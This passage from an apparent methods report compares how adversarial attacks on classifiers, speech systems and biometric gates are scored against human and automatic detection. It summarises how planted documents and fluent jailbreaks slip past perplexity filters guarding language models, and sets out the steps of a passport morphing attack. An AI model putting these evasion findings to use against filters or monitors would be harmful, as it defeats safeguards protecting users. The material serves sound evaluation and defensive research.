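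The individual figures are imprecise. Most of these tests use 100 pairs of images, which gives a margin of error of up to 10 points either way, and the same attack with the same budget scored 60% on Astra instead of 68% in the paper's main comparison. But M-Attack-V2 is ahead at every budget on every model in the table, which is better evidence than any single pair of figures.

The ends of a curve are a useful check on the test. The ASR among correctly classified images has to be zero at a budget of zero, where the attacker can change nothing, and should be close to 100% at a budget of 255, where he can replace the whole picture. A curve that levels off well below 100% suggests that the search for an attack got stuck. If a curve is high at the smallest budget and barely rises after that, the model may have been making most of those errors without the attack.

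Curl and colleagues tested 3,500 combinations of medical image set, attack, budget and model. When they made attacks on one convolutional network (the older kind of image classifier) and tried them on another, the ASR stayed nearly flat, between 75.5% and 79.0%, as the budget rose from 2 steps to 32. Across all combinations, ASR had a correlation of −0.11 with SSIM, −0.04 with PSNR and 0.03 with the L2 norm. They conclude that ASR and distortion describe different aspects of an attack, and that ASR alone is not an adequate measure of risk.

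The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect from 3,500 combinations. The models had learned from everyday photographs, and Curl and colleagues did not train them further on the medical images. They also count every misclassified image as a success, even if the model would have got it wrong without the attack. A network that has never learned to tell skin lesions apart would probably make many such mistakes at every budget. Results for unaltered images would show how much of the 75.5% is due to the attack. For the other family of models, transformers, the ASR of attacks prepared on the target itself was between 99.5% and 100% at every budget, so it varied too little to reveal a correlation. The flat curves may therefore be due more to the choice of models than to a general property of adversarial images.

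### Asking people

Researchers have tested in different ways whether people notice a change to an image. In a side-by-side test, viewers see the original and the altered image together. This suits a threat model in which someone, such as a broadcaster with the master copy of a film, can compare the two. In a single-image test, viewers see one image at a time and judge whether it is genuine, which is closer to what a content moderator does.

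Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, used the side-by-side design to test an "invisible patch". Their attack alters only one square of the image, covering 14% of it, in three steps:

1. It looks for a place that matters to the classifier and has a busy texture, where people are bad at spotting changes.
2. It starts from the original pixels in that square and adjusts them to make the classifier give the attacker's chosen label. It penalises changes more heavily where the eye is sensitive, and makes pixels lighter or darker without changing their basic colour.
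3. It stops when the classifier is 90% confident in the chosen label.

A pixel may change by any amount. For comparison, Dutta and Zhang used a conventional attack, MPGD, which may change each pixel in its patch by at most 16 steps.

Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning each saw 20 pairs of images, ten for each attack. Every pair had one clean and one altered image. Participants could answer that the left image was altered, that the right one was, that both looked clean or that both looked altered. They identified the altered image in 94.5% of the MPGD pairs and 4.2% of the invisible-patch pairs. MPGD was the attack with a strict limit on its pixel changes, yet participants nearly always noticed them, so a small norm doesn't guarantee that a change will go unnoticed.

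The 94.5% shows that the participants were paying attention and knew what to look for, which makes the 4.2% more credible. But they may still have partly noticed the invisible patches. Someone who slightly suspects one image can answer "both look clean" every time, even if they would pick the altered image 70% of the time when forced to choose. The glaring patches in half the pairs may also have made the images with invisible patches look clean by comparison. Every pair included an altered image, so the study does not measure how often people see alterations that are not there.

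How much viewers notice also depends on whether they know to look for changes. Participants knew this in Dutta and Zhang's study, and in the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Fazlija and colleagues described below. A person scrolling through holiday photographs will probably notice less, if anyone sees the image at all. To test this, a researcher could give people another task, such as captioning the pictures, and ask only afterwards whether anything seemed odd.

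### Hits and false alarms

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate from the same viewers. If people flag 42% of the altered images in a test and 40% of the clean ones, they are barely better than guessing. If they flag only 5% of the clean ones, they are clearly noticing some of the alterations.

Psychologists separate what viewers can see from how readily they cry foul with a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

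$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of altered images flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images flagged. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(50\%)=0$ and $z(5\%)\approx-1.64$. In the model behind the formula, every image arouses some suspicion, and the amount varies from image to image. Altered images arouse $d'$ standard deviations more on average. Viewers flag an image if their suspicion passes a threshold. As with the face-recognition gate, moving the threshold changes both rates but not $d'$.

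A $d'$ of zero means pure guessing. In the example, a hit rate of 42% gives a $d'$ of about 0.05 if the false-alarm rate is 40%, and about 1.4 if it is 5%.

Zhao and colleagues measured both rates. Ten groups of participants looked at 50 images one at a time, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and labelled each as "perturbed" or "clean". The table shows their answers alongside the attack's success on Astra at the same budgets. The $d'$ values follow from the two rates.

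| Budget | ASR on Astra | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 68% | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |
| 8 steps | 44% | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |

Zhao and colleagues stress that 58% of the altered images got past viewers at the larger budget of 16 steps, even though the viewers had been told to look. But these viewers were very reluctant to flag an image. With the same $d'$ of 1.85, viewers willing to flag 18% of the clean images would catch about 82% of the altered ones. The viewers caught 42% of the altered images at 16 steps and 27.4% at 8 steps, but these figures understate the gap between the budgets, because at 8 steps the viewers had become more willing to flag any image. If they had been equally willing at 16 steps, flagging 6.9% of the clean images, they would have caught about 64% of the altered ones.

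These values assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for clean and altered images. They are also sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate when that rate is low. If the actual false alarm rate at 16 steps were 4% instead of 2%, $d'$ would be about 1.5, still well above the value at 8 steps.

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, told them falsely that exactly half were altered, and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. These percentages have to average 50%, however noticeable the changes were, because everyone had to choose 20 of the 40. The test can therefore rank the attacks, but the 32% is not a detection rate for M-Attack-V2.

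### Six attacks that people noticed

Fazlija and colleagues ran the largest of the three viewer studies, with 346 participants. Each participant first had to pass tests for colour blindness and for spotting doctored pictures. They then rated a random mixture of 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The study included six more images to check that participants were paying attention.

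Three of the attacks recolour the image. SemanticAdv shifts the colours of the whole image, while cAdv and NCF recolour parts of it. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

| Attack | ASR | Altered images, average rating | Real images, average rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
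| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

To call an attack imperceptible, a researcher has to show that the two averages are practically the same. An ordinary significance test can't show this because it tests for a difference, and a study with only a few inattentive viewers would fail to find one for almost any attack. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the averages differ by more than a set bound, here 0.2 points in either direction. An attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in both directions, and none of the six attacks passed.

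Fazlija and colleagues derived the bound of 0.2 from a simulation in which they repeatedly drew 50 participants at random from their first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of the real photographs varied by chance. The bound therefore reflects noise in the ratings, and nobody has shown that a gap of 0.3 would matter to an attacker. But the choice of bound hardly affects the result, since even a bound of 1.0 would be smaller than the smallest gap in the table.

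Some features of the test made it harder for the attacks to go unnoticed. The classifier had been trained to resist small pixel changes, and the researchers picked photographs that it recognised with high confidence, so the attacks may have needed cruder alterations than usual. The participants had also just been taught how to recognise modified images. However, they rated only whether the images looked modified, so the study did not test whether the altered images still showed what their labels said. ACA in particular produces a new image that only vaguely resembles the original.

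Subtler attacks also made people doubt the real photographs. Their scores averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments, but 0.72 alongside ACA's images and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's. Participants in those two experiments took about four minutes longer. Zhao and colleagues' viewers also flagged more clean images at the smaller budget. A false alarm rate from another experiment therefore can't replace one measured in the same session.

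Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the classifier doesn't correlate with imperceptibility, but in their table the more successful attacks seem easier to notice. NCF succeeds most often and is the easiest to notice, AdvPP succeeds least often and is the hardest, and the rank correlation between ASR and the gap is about 0.7. A seventh attack, tested separately, fits this pattern with an ASR of 3.6% and a gap of 1.0, but seven attacks are too few to be sure either way. Among images made by the same attack, they found almost no link between how noticeable an image was and how many of four other classifiers it fooled.

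### Can software replace the viewers?

A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, so software that could predict the ratings would be useful. Fazlija and colleagues tried 15 scores that compare an altered image with its original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. The best rank correlation that any score achieved with the human ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and no more than 0.17 for each of the other four attacks. SSIM ranked last for SemanticAdv, at 0.07, perhaps because that attack mainly changes colours.

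Noise in the ratings accounts for some of this. With 61 participants and more than 1,800 different NCF images, each image got fewer than two ratings on average, and no score could predict those well. But AdvPP's images got about ten ratings each, and the best score on them still reached only 0.10.

Scores that compare whole collections of images did no better at ranking the attacks. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic measures of quality and variety, NCF came first, AdvPP fifth and ACA last, even though people found NCF the easiest attack to spot.

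GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also rated the images, with much the same instructions as the participants. Using it to rate one attack's altered versions of all 2,966 originals would cost at most about $5. It judged 96% of the real photographs to be real. It judged 89% to 95% of the images from four of the attacks to be modified, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. It could cheaply weed out obvious attacks, but it failed on the subtle ones, where a tester most needs an answer. A newer model might do better, but it would need the same comparison with human viewers before testers relied on it.

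### Multiplying success by similarity

Curl and colleagues want to develop a single measure that combines success, image quality and the size of the change. The simplest version is an ASR in which each success counts in proportion to its SSIM:

$$\text{weighted ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \times \text{SSIM}(x_i, x_i')$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if attack $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. This improves on the plain ASR because an attacker can no longer get a perfect score by drastically changing the image. Replacing a photo of a cat with one of a dog, for example, would score very low.

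The table uses Dutta and Zhang's results for one classifier. It shows the average attack success rate (ASR) multiplied by the average structural similarity (SSIM), first within the patch and then over the whole image. The whole-image figures are estimates, calculated as if the other 86% of the image were unchanged. Google Patch is an older attack that was not designed to be inconspicuous.

| Attack | ASR | SSIM within the patch | Weighted ASR, patch only | Weighted ASR, whole image | Spotted by viewers |
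|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch | 99.1% | 0.01 | 1% | 85% | not tested |
| MPGD | 97.8% | 0.79 | 77% | 95% | 94.5% |
| Invisible patch | 99.5% | 0.94 | 94% | 99% | 4.2% |

Both weighted columns put the attacks in the right order, but the gaps between the scores are badly wrong. MPGD, which viewers nearly always spotted, scores 95% over the whole image, only four points below the patch they nearly always missed. Even Google Patch scores 85%, although it covers a seventh of the picture with something that looks nothing like the original. An SSIM of 0.79 does not mean that 79% of people will be fooled, so a percentage multiplied by SSIM can't be read as a percentage.

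A weighted rate also doesn't show how much the success rate and the image similarity each contributed to it. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time with an SSIM of 0.6 gets 54%, and so does one that succeeds 60% of the time with an SSIM of 0.9. The first might suit someone pirating a boxing match, and the second might suit someone who has to get past a moderator. Readers who have both numbers can choose between the attacks, and can still calculate the weighted rate.

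If a single figure is necessary, the share of attempts that both fool the model and get past human viewers has a clearer meaning. Zhao and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for Astra, assuming that noticeable images are no more likely to fool the model than others. At 16 steps, 68% of attacks succeed and 58% of the altered images go unflagged, so about 39% do both. At 8 steps, the figure is 32%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the viewers' false alarm rates differed. If viewers had flagged 6.9% of the clean images in both cases, the 16-step figure would fall to about 24%, and the smaller budget would be better for the attacker. A tester can avoid the assumption about noticeable images by showing viewers the same images she sends to the model and counting those that fool the model and go unflagged.

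## How noticeable changed text and sound are

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 4 steps out of 255 without anyone seeing it, but any change to a letter replaces it with a different one, which anyone reading the text can see. Some letters from different alphabets look identical, but a program can check for them. How much an attack degrades a text therefore depends on how the new words affect a reader. They may change the meaning, break the rules of grammar or make the reader suspicious.

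*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) restates these costs as constraints that an altered text should meet. It illustrates each constraint with a violation, made by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | Change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
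| Grammaticality | No new grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ | Several garbled words |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

The constraints on an attack depend on the threat model. A student who disguises a copied essay needs correct grammar, while someone who distributes a pirated book only has to preserve the meaning.

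### One word in a film review

TextFooler, an attack from 2019, replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's prediction changes. Morris and colleagues ran it on a review that called a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". The classifier labeled the review negative with 83.9% confidence. After TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", the classifier labeled it positive with 99.8% confidence.

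But the change turns the film from forgettable to memorable, or at least just about memorable. The new sentence still criticises the film as "ho-hum", but someone who saw only that sentence could fairly call it positive. The classifier would then have labelled the new text correctly. As with the cat and the dog, only the error-region definition of success would reject this example.

A small perturbation budget prevents this problem with images, but limiting the number of changed words works less well, because changing even one word can reverse the meaning of a review.

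### What happened when the constraints applied

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older synonym attack, GeneticAttack. For each attack and set of texts, paid online raters judged 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier, giving ten ratings per text. They rated whether the change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

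*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, also used human judges. Two judges for each task rated each altered sentence as similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues think this kind of question makes an attack look better than it is, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

They then made TextFooler stricter. It could replace a word only if software scored the new word and the new sentence as close enough in meaning to the originals, and if the new sentence passed the grammar checker. They had set the thresholds for closeness with the help of human ratings.

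| Texts | ASR before | ASR after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Nearly all of the fall in the attack success rate (ASR) came from the requirement to preserve meaning. On the single sentences, removing the grammar check raised the ASR only from 10.6% to 11.6%, but removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%.

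The constraints also changed which attack looked better. TextFooler's inventors had reported a higher ASR than GeneticAttack's, but only because their constraints were looser. Under identical constraints, GeneticAttack's search method did slightly better, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, although it needed over 40 times as many queries.

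The strict figures probably understate what an attacker could do, because automatic checks also discard good changes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) measured this for a newer kind of check, a language model, using 529 non-adversarial edits to reviews. The model agreed with the human majority in 92% of pairs on whether an aspect of the review had changed, about as often as a single person did. But the full acceptance rule, which also covered fluency, rejected half of the edits that people considered correct and 84% of the failed ones.

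### What readers notice

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest study of this kind, had 378 people read original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks. Every altered review had fooled a classifier. Readers gave 71.86% of the altered reviews the correct label, positive or negative, compared with 88.78% of the originals. They suspected a computer of altering 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the originals.

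Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute all the wrong labels on altered texts (28%) to the attacks, but readers also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. If labelling and suspicion were independent, readers would have labelled about 29% of the altered texts correctly without suspecting them. The two probably aren't independent, and the true share could be as high as 40%. The sample may also have made the attacks look clumsier than usual, because the researchers spread it evenly over light and heavy alterations.

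Readers labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, not significantly fewer than the originals. Morris and colleagues' raters doubted that TextFooler preserved meaning, but both findings can be true because a review can change its meaning and still be negative, for example if "dull" becomes "confusing". An attacker who only needs a hostile review to stay hostile can therefore ignore much of the semantics constraint. Readers were about equally suspicious in the two studies. They flagged 57% of TextFooler's texts and 19% of the originals in 2020, and 61.5% and 21% in 2023, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.1 both times.

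The 2023 results on grammar are harder to believe. Readers apparently reported fewer errors in more heavily altered texts, and were less suspicious of texts with errors. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. If the answers were accidentally reversed in the analysis, that would explain both results.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that suspicion rose with the number of changed words. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) attacked language models under different limits on word substitutions and found that the ASR rose with the number of changed words too. An attacker therefore has to trade a higher ASR against more suspicion, as with the size of a change to an image.

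Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, and changes may be harder to notice in longer texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) altered academic papers to mislead language models that review them. People with experience of academic writing found synonym swaps hard to locate even when they knew about the attack.

Some recent studies use a language model in place of human readers. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check film reviews altered by five attacks. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly. The altered reviews scored 61% to 66% for keeping their meaning and 28% to 38% for fluency. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) studied attacks that rename the variables in programs. Renaming doesn't change what a program does, but GPT-4 rated many of the new names as unnatural, and its scores were consistent with those of experienced programmers.

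Sometimes the attacker wants people to notice the message. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) studies abusive messages that people can read but moderation software misses. The cost of such an attack is the share of readers who don't understand the message, and an attacker who accepts losing some readers has more ways to evade the software.

### Added sound

The simplest measure of a sound added to a recording is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

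$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{power of the original}}{\text{power of the added sound}}$$

If speech has 1,000 times the power of the added noise, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 30 dB. Like the norms used for images, SNR does not depend on where the noise falls. The same hiss may be inaudible during a loud vowel and obvious in the pause that follows.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, compared seven noises with the same energy. In their test, 112 listeners rated how audible each noise was in a recording, from 1 (imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable). Clean recordings averaged 1.17. Zhang and colleagues' own noise, which lies between 5 and 20 Hz, below the normal range of hearing, averaged 1.33. The other six each averaged at least 3.75.

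They also measured how much each noise reduced the accuracy of six audio language models, which answer questions about recordings. Ordinary random noise reduced accuracy almost as much as the low-frequency noise; the average difference was 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The two attacks were about equally successful, but listeners noticed one and hardly noticed the other.

The 1.33 may be partly due to the equipment, however. The models received the digital file, while the listeners used ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, most of which reproduce very little sound below 20 Hz. A real attacker would need a special low-frequency source, and people can sometimes hear or feel such sounds if they are strong enough. Zhang and colleagues only simulated what a microphone would receive.

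An attacker can also hide noise within the range of hearing. As *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) explains, a loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies imperceptible, an effect known as masking. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, used it against programs that remove background noise from speech:

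1. They cut the recording into short windows and measured how loud each frequency was in each window.
2. They calculated the level below which the recording should mask any added sound. Masking also works across time, so they counted sounds up to 100 milliseconds earlier and 20 milliseconds later.
3. They lowered these levels by 12 dB, to about a sixteenth of the power, because listeners in earlier studies had still heard masked attacks.
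4. They adjusted the noise to make the program's output as unintelligible as possible, cutting it back wherever it exceeded the limit.

For the listening test, they lowered the levels by 16 dB and recruited 15 audio researchers. In an ABX test, a listener hears two recordings, A and B, and then says which of them a third, X, matches. Over 12 pairs of clean and attacked recordings, the listeners were right 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 15 listeners that is weak evidence that nobody could hear the noise. If they heard it in some trials and guessed in the rest, 59% means they heard it in about 18% of trials. However, the listeners were experts and could compare the attacked recording with a clean one, which an attacker's victims usually can't do.

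The attack still worked at this level. Listeners could transcribe almost none of the programs' output, although the attacked recordings were reasonably intelligible before processing. In separate computer tests, stricter limits reduced the damage, mainly in quiet recordings, which have less sound to mask the noise. With the levels lowered by only 8 dB, the noise produced an audible crackle.

*GhostWord* (2026) hides a trigger in one word of a recording to make a speech recogniser fail. Twenty listeners each heard 50 altered recordings and chose the altered word from three candidates, or "None". They were right 42.4% of the time. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and a gap of 17 points over 1,000 answers is far too big to be luck, though the study calls the result only modestly above guessing. Listeners noticed between 23% of the triggers, if they guessed whenever they heard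 nothing, and 42%, if they chose "None" instead. All the recordings were altered, so the test did not measure a false alarm rate.

People can also hear a sound without finding it suspicious. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) generated music that makes a translation system output the attacker's chosen message. The music succeeded in 31 to 38 of 60 attempts, depending on the target language, when it was played aloud and recorded by a microphone. Twenty listeners rated the music's quality highly, which the study takes as evidence that it is imperceptible. But the listeners could hear the music, so their ratings show at most that it sounded harmless.

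### What a filter notices

Software may detect a change that people miss. Zhang and colleagues built a detector for their low-frequency noise, and its best version caught at least 97% of the attacked recordings in each of four test sets. On a set of emotional speech, however, only 81% of its alarms were correct. If the set contained equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings, the detector flagged 23% of the clean ones. A version trained only on audiobooks flagged about 69% of them. The system asks users to repeat themselves after each alarm, so these false alarms would soon annoy them.

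For text, the usual filter measures perplexity, which is how improbable a language model finds the words. If the model gives the $N$ words of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, each based on the words before it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

A text in which every word had a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10. Suppose an attacker replaces one word with an odd synonym whose probability is 1 in 10,000, and the other probabilities stay the same. The perplexity of a 100-word text rises only to 10.7, but the perplexity of a ten-word window containing the synonym rises to 20. A filter that checks short windows can therefore catch an awkward word that a person skimming the page would overlook.

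Legitimate text can be improbable too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity, so a threshold that suits ordinary emails could reject many of a programmer's. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets its threshold to allow a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reports some results at 10%. These rates help compare detectors, but they are 100 and 200 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final filters refused (0.05%).

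A perplexity filter works best on attacks that produce gibberish. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), documents planted to hijack a language model had an average perplexity of 154.1, against 46.6 for clean financial documents. A filter should easily detect that difference, but the study shows that an attacker can remove it without changing what the document tells the model to do.

Other attacks use text that is fluent from the start. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested whether perplexity could distinguish planted documents from clean ones in three collections, and reported AUCs of 0.548, 0.760 and 0.197, where 0.5 is guessing. The lowest figure was for financial texts, where the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the clean ones 20.1. A filter that rejected improbable texts there would mostly reject clean ones. The other study used the same collection but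 measured perplexity with an older language model, and its clean documents averaged 46.6, so a threshold chosen for one model may be useless with another.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreaks. The filter flagged none of them at any threshold, including the 346 that succeeded. The job applicant's hidden instruction from the start of this report would probably pass the filter too, because it is ordinary English, but a recruiter who read it would spot it at once.

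## How biometric standards tie attack success to false rejections

Biometric systems recognise people by their faces, fingerprints, irises or voices. Like the office gate in the earlier example, they can look secure by turning everyone away. Since 2023, an international standard has called for people who test these systems against impostors to report the share of attacks that succeed plus the share of legitimate users rejected.

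The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers attacks in which someone presents a sensor with something meant to mislead it, such as a printed photograph, a gelatine fingertip or a recorded voice. These are called presentation attacks. An impostor wants to be taken for someone else, so his fake has to match that person's record. A concealer, such as a man on a watch list, only wants to avoid being matched with his own record.

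Gomez-Barrero, Scherhag and colleagues (2018) point out in *Vulnerability Evaluation for Presentation + Morphing Attacks* that a fake only has to fool the machine at an unattended gate, but its appearance matters more if a guard is watching. This is the biometric version of perceptibility. ISO/IEC requires testers to report how closely the attacks were supervised.

Many biometric systems try to detect fakes before they compare anything, and the detector can mistake a real person for a fake. For example, an impostor can use makeup to resemble his victim, and this attack is hard to detect because many honest users wear makeup too, according to *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024). Busch leads one of the ISO/IEC working groups on biometrics.

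### Measuring the detector and the whole gate

The standard has separate measures for the detector and for the complete system.

| Measure | What it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Detector | Share of attacks that the detector takes for genuine |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Detector | Share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks |
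| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Whole system | Share of impostor attacks that the system accepts |
| False reject rate (FRR) | Whole system | Share of genuine presentations that the system rejects |

IAPAR is therefore an attack success rate (ASR), and FRR is the corresponding false rejection rate. Testers calculate APCER and IAPAR separately for each attack species, a class of fakes made by the same method. Silicone fingerprints from one mould-making process are one species, even if they copy different people's fingers.

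Suppose the detector accepts 30% of silicone fingerprints, and 60% of those match the victim's record. The APCER is 30%, but the IAPAR is 18%. Suppose also that the detector rejects 2% of genuine users, and the comparison step fails to recognise 3% of the rest. The BPCER is 2%, and the FRR is about 4.9%. A maker who published only the BPCER would leave out more than half of the rejections of genuine users.

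Biometric products also come with a false accept rate (FAR), which is easy to confuse with IAPAR. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, defines FAR in terms of "zero-effort" impostors, who simply present their own face or finger. Someone wearing a mask of the victim's face has a much better chance of being accepted. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) describes a test in which masks succeeded up to 28.2% of the time at a threshold that gave a FAR of 0.1%. The systems stopped the masks at a stricter threshold that cut the FAR to 0.01%.

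For the detector, ISO/IEC allows a single summary figure, the BPCER at a fixed APCER. BPCER20 is the share of genuine users flagged when the detector lets through one attack in 20, or 5%. BPCER10 and BPCER100 fix the APCER at 10% and 1%. In the earlier example with ten attacks and twenty legitimate requests, a threshold of 0.30 lets one attack through and refuses four legitimate requests, so the BPCER10 is 20%. Carlini and Wagner instead recommended fixing the false rejection rate and reporting the share of attacks caught. With either method, a tester can't improve one rate by worsening the other and hide the change.

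The tester can still influence the result by deciding who counts as a genuine user. A maker of fingerprint readers might define a proper presentation as one with perfectly clean fingers, and a test limited to those would find few false rejections. ISO/IEC warns that real systems must handle a range of ordinary fingers, and that detectors may make most of their mistakes on users who barely meet the maker's specifications. Testers must define genuine presentations for the intended users and give their reasons.

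### The most successful species

An average over all attacks can hide an open door. ISO/IEC illustrates this with two systems and ten attack species.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped, species 1 to 9 | 100% | 85% |
| Attacks stopped, species 10 | 0% | 85% |
| Attacks stopped overall | 90% | 85% |
| APCER of the most successful species | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but it is less secure because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. If something else, such as a guard, stopped attackers from using the tenth species, System 1 would be better, because every species sometimes works on System 2.

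System 2 is not very safe either. If each attempt independently has a 15% chance of success, an attacker who gets five attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of attempts a product allows therefore matters as much as its APCER, and testers must report that number.

When testers summarise a detector's resistance to attackers of a given ability, ISO/IEC recommends using the APCER of the most successful species within those attackers' reach. Attack potential, a rating of the knowledge, skill, time and equipment an attack needs, determines what is within reach. A sensible attacker will choose the fake most likely to work, and may have recipes that the laboratory never tried. Attackers who know less than the laboratory, and choose a fake at random or because it is easy to make, will succeed less often than this APCER indicates.

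Like the success rate at an attack's best setting, this figure can rise but not fall as the tester adds species, so a more thorough laboratory will tend to make the same product look worse. Readers therefore need to know how many species the laboratory tried, and the standard also requires testers to report that number.

### Two people, one passport

The practice of adding attack success to false rejections began with a different attack, on passport photographs. In many countries, applicants bring their own photograph, so two people can arrange to share a passport:

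1. A criminal finds an accomplice who looks like him, and they blend their portraits into one face, called a morph.
2. The accomplice applies for a passport with the morph. It resembles him closely enough to satisfy the official.
3. The passport's chip now holds the blended face. At an automatic border gate, a camera compares this face with the traveller's, and it may match either of them.

The attack works only if the morph matches both people. If it matched only the accomplice, he would simply have a poor photograph in his own passport. Scherhag, Nautsch and colleagues (2017), in *Biometric Systems under Morphing Attacks*, therefore proposed a success rate of its own for this attack, the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR):

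$$\text{MMPMR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left[\min_{n} S_m^n > \tau\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of morphs, $S_m^n$ is the similarity score between morph $m$ and a new photograph of contributor $n$, and $\tau$ is the decision threshold. The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. Because the formula takes the minimum score, a morph succeeds only if it matches every contributor. A morph that scores 0.9 with the accomplice and 0.6 with the criminal fails at a threshold of 0.7. Counting each comparison separately would instead give a 50% success rate.

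A traveller can usually try a gate more than once, which again makes it necessary to decide how to count attempts. Suppose the gate takes ten photographs of each person, and the morph matches eight of the accomplice's and three of the criminal's. Researchers have scored such a case in three ways:

- MinMax-MMPMR counts it as a success, because each person got through at least once.
- ProdAvg-MMPMR multiplies the two shares and scores it as 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
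- The fully mated version, FMMPMR, counts it as a failure, because some attempts did not match.

Scherhag and colleagues proposed the first two and prefer the second when there are many photographs, because with enough of them almost anyone will match once by accident.

The attackers also have to choose how to mix the two faces. A morph that contains more of the accomplice is more likely to get past the official, but less likely to let the criminal through the gate. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Franco and colleagues, 2022) tested almost 6,000 morphs on four face-recognition systems. With an equal mix, 53.5% of the morphs matched both people at least once in ten attempts on at least one system. With a 30:70 mix, 25.8% did.

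### From a difference to a sum

MMPMR depends on the threshold, like any ASR. A border agency can reduce it to zero by setting the threshold so high that the gate hardly recognises anyone. To take account of this, Scherhag and colleagues compared the MMPMR with the share of genuine comparisons that succeed. This share is $1-\text{FNMR}$, where the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that the system wrongly rejects. They called the result the relative morph match rate (RMMR):

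$$\text{RMMR} = 1 + \text{MMPMR} - (1 - \text{FNMR}) = \text{MMPMR} + \text{FNMR}$$

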